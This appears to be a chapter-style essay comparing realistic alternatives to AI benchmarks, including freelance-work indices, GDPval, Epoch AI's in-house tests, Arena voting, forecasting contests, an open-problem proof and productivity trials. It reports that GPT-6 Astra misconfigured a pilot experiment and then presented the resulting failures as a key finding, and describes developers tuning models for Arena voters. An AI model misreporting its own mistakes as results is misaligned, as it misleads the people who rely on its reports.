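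Leakage is a moderate risk. The makers keep 230 of the projects private, and nobody can find any of the briefs by searching the web. Testing a hosted model sends the briefs to its developer, but not the professionals' finished work. A developer could also buy thousands more past projects from freelancers as practice material, since the makers paid an average of $41 for each. Scale AI helped create the index and runs the grading, so it has the same conflict of interest here as with its SEAL leaderboards.

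Outsiders can inspect only the ten public projects and the grading software, so they can't repeat the full test. The test also takes a lot of labor and money. Three graders each spend 11.4 minutes per project, or about 137 hours in total for one model. The Center for AI Safety's budget is $50 per project, or $12,000 per model, except for Fable 5, where it is $150 per project, or $36,000.

Even the whole index covers only part of remote work, since it includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or colleagues. Forecasters also cannot assume that agents will master short projects before long ones, because the agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took professionals longer.

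### Which jobs should count?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses more self-contained tasks. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. Experts wrote the tasks and compared models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The 71% agreement is arguably more reassuring than the 94.4% for the Remote Labor Index. Models and professionals were fairly evenly matched on GDPval, so random graders would have agreed only about half the time.

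OpenAI recommended private tasks graded by trained reviewers when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk of leaks, and a trained reviewer can accept a good solution that a fixed test would reject. The company acknowledged that this approach takes a lot of resources.

Models already performed nearly as well as professionals on GDPval when the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use realistic paid work, so realism alone doesn't determine what a test measures. GDPval has many writing, research and administrative tasks, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index has more design, video and architecture work.

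Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that anyone tracking the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will be most valuable. GDPx, a newer test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. The selection of fields is reasonable for an investor in AI, but a labour ministry would need to know about the missing ones. As with a composite index, the total depends on the makers' judgement about what matters.

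Together, these tests still cover little of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to a US government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Only 208 occupations have a task with at least five test prompts. The gaps are largest in fields that involve physical work or other people. The benchmarks cover 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, compared with 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics. Mercor makes such tests and benefits if developers want more of them, but its counts are simple enough for others to check.

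### An organisation's own tasks

An employer can test models on its own work, which avoids arguments about the wider economy. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

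Epoch AI graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against the standards it sets for its staff. The models met 65% of the standards on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An exam question would rarely expose this mistake because the examiner normally designs the experiment.

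Hong ran a second round in November 2026. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which again averaged 65%. This difference did not show up in benchmark scores. The two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). None of the six models in Hong's second round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

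The October results suggest the same thing. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but only level with it on Epoch AI's tasks. The Claude models may be better at this kind of work than their index scores suggest, or they may suit Epoch AI's particular tasks and standards.

When two models are compared on only a few tasks, chance can greatly affect the result. Suppose the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 20 points across tasks. With 11 tasks, the average gap has a standard error of 6 points, so a 17-point lead is convincing. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9 points, and the same lead falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

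The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test useful but lowers the average score. For example, if 11 tasks average 65%, adding one with a perfect score would raise the average to about 68%.

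Any organisation can copy the method. For example, it could have two models redo 40 recent pieces of work and ask experienced staff to pick the better version of each without knowing which model produced it. If the staff prefer model A on 26 tasks and model B on 14, the result is not conclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The comparison mainly requires staff time. Work that has never been public is unlikely to have leaked into the models' training data, but sending it to a hosted model may reveal confidential information.

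When an employer tests models on its own files, outsiders can't easily repeat the test because they don't have the files or share the employer's standards. This matters little if the employer is only choosing a tool, but it matters more when a company publishes the result as evidence for others, as OpenAI did with its internal coding test for GPT-5.5.

### Letting users vote

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which predict the chance that model A beats model B:

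P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model 400 points ahead should win about 91% of its contests, but one that is 20 points ahead should win only 53%. Detecting that smaller lead from direct contests takes roughly 1,200 votes.

Arena has no answer key to leak, and users keep supplying new requests. But the votes show only which answer people prefer, and a user who asks for medical advice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model handles long, consequential tasks. They also believe that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible, but their criticism of voting doesn't depend on that.

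*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Arena favoured large companies. Arena let developers test many versions privately and publish only the best, as Meta did with Llama 4. It also showed closed models to users more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

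Data from Arena can help a developer train for the test. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses requests from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The site's operator disputed the paper's simulations and its account of the rules. It replied that it had announced its policy on private testing, that every developer could test models privately, and that it published scores only for models that developers released. It added that new votes after release would correct a score inflated by luck in testing.

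That reply deals with luck but not with tuning. If a version gets a lucky score from 3,000 test votes and then gets 27,000 more votes, only about a tenth of the luck remains in the combined result. But if a developer tries 27 versions and picks the one whose style voters like best, new votes will confirm that people like it. The score then accurately measures popularity on Arena, but a buyer who wants reliable code learns little from it. The assurance about released models had also failed in April 2025, when Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The operator then tightened its rules.

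Other researchers can reanalyse the votes that the operator releases, but they can't easily recruit a comparable crowd. An Arena score costs a developer little money because volunteers do the grading.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

In forecasting contests, like the CAFA 5 protein competition, contestants predict answers that don't exist yet, so the answers can't leak into a model's training data. For example, a model has to estimate whether a bill will pass next month, however much of the web it has memorised.

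The forecasting website Metaculus compares forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Its logarithmic scoring gives A this lead over B on a question:

lead = 100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

where p_A and p_B are those probabilities. Suppose that A gives an event an 80% chance and B gives it 70%. If it happens, A gains 13 points on B. If it doesn't, A loses 41, because A gave only 20% to the true outcome and B gave 30%. The rule rewards forecasters who state their uncertainty honestly, an ability that most exam-style tests ignore.

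AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points, meaning the professionals had typically given the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did.

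These results concern bots, which combine a model with search tools, instructions and often several rounds of forecasts. A good bot with an older model might beat a poor bot with a newer one. Teams also tend to forecast better than their individual members, so the tie does not show that any one model matches a professional. A bot can also look up the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on events. This is a sensible way to forecast, but the bot's score then partly reflects other people's judgement.

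Small differences take many questions to detect. If one bot's lead over another typically varies by 40 points from question to question, its average lead over 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, far too large to separate two leading bots that are one point apart. The organisers also have to wait for the events to happen, and some models may be out of date by the time the results arrive. As in other one-off competitions, later models can't join on equal terms, so they need new questions.

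### Solving open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem offers similar protection, and its solution can be checked very reliably. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

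Contamination with a known solution can't explain this result, because no solution existed. Claude had presumably trained on many partial results and methods from earlier work on the problem, but any mathematician who works on it studies these too. The ability being tested is turning them into a complete proof. The grading also avoids the main fault of SWE-bench, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem, whatever names and methods it uses. People only have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

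The proof shows that Claude, working with an expert, could solve at least one extremely hard problem. It doesn't show how often Claude would succeed on others. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, and a company can announce its successes without listing its failures. The proof would be equally valid whether it came from a single attempt or was the only success in 1,000 attempts at different problems, but the two cases would suggest very different abilities. Even if Claude had tried only this problem, one success in one attempt would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

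The proof also can't be used to rank Claude against other models. Their developers may not have tried the problem, or may have used less computing power on it. A fair comparison is no longer possible, because the proof is public and developers can train future models on it. Alpöge guided the approach until the late stages, so the result partly reflects one mathematician's skill.

An organiser could measure models' success rates and rank them by choosing 50 open problems in advance, giving every model the same budget and human help, and reporting every failure. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of this kind. The organiser would still learn little about weaker models, which would all score zero, and would have to replace each solved problem with one of unknown difficulty.

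### Trials of people working with AI

Most companies want to know whether a model will make their staff more productive. A controlled trial measures this directly by choosing at random which people can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be faster, or may use it mainly for tasks that suit it.

In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%, so a survey would have given the wrong answer.

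In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. This doesn't contradict METR's trial, because ChatGPT can draft a press release from a short description, while METR's programmers were working on large projects that they already knew better than the AI did.

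Leaked test answers are a minor problem in these trials, because the tasks come from the participants' work or are new to them. But trials are slow and expensive. METR paid its programmers $150 an hour for tasks that took about two hours each, or roughly $74,000 in total. Both trials used models that are now obsolete, so neither result describes current ones.

Trials are also poorly suited to ranking models. Narrowing METR's interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,400, and comparing several models would take even more. Other researchers can repeat the design with new participants, but this is getting harder. METR reported in February 2026 that it had trouble running a follow-up because some programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out would make AI's benefit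 look smaller.

### Alternatives that are benchmarks under another name

Most of these alternatives are also benchmarks, because they compare models on a set of tasks with a grading rule and a metric. They differ in having more realistic tasks, more expensive graders or answers that come later. Mazeika and colleagues call the Remote Labor Index a benchmark, and Epoch AI lists the tests on its own work among its benchmarks.

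| Evidence | What it measures | Exposure to leaked answers | Can others repeat it? | Main cost | Is it a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | Low to moderate | Only on ten public projects | Human grading and long agent runs | Yes |
| GDPval | Self-contained professional tasks | Low for private tasks | On the 220 public tasks | Expert writers and graders | Yes |
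| In-house tests | One organisation's work | Low if the files are private | Rarely | Staff time | Yes, if the tasks and standards stay consistent |
| Arena | Users' preferences | No answer key, but developers can tune for voters | Only by recruiting another crowd | A great many votes | Yes, with constantly changing tasks |
| Forecasting contests | Judgement about future events | Almost none | With new questions | Waiting for the events | Yes, renewed each round |
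| One open problem | Whether success is possible | No known solution to leak | Anyone can recheck the proof, but not the attempt | Unpredictable computing costs | No |
| Controlled trials | Effect on people's work | Low | With new participants | Participants' time | No, unless they compare several models on common tasks |

An automation rate may be much better evidence about paid work than an MMLU score, but whoever measures it still has to choose the tasks, check the graders, report the scaffold and allow for chance. The methods for repairing benchmarks therefore apply to it too, which limits the case for abandoning benchmarks.

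Arena and forecasting contests are the easiest to extend to the whole field, since developers can enter almost any model that produces text. But both measure something narrow. The Remote Labor Index could provide a broader comparison of the leading models, but testing dozens of versions a year would require thousands of hours of grading. Companies' in-house tests use different tasks and standards, so their scores can't be compared directly. If many companies tested the same two models and reported which did better on each task, an outside body could still combine those results.

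Even then, realistic tests might not produce a single ranking. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 did far better than GPT-6.2 Astra on work from the research institute Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on the 206 tasks of GDPx that same month, but describes it as bad at software engineering. Both results can be right, because Epoch AI's reports and charts have little in common with GDPx tasks such as chip design or quantitative trading.
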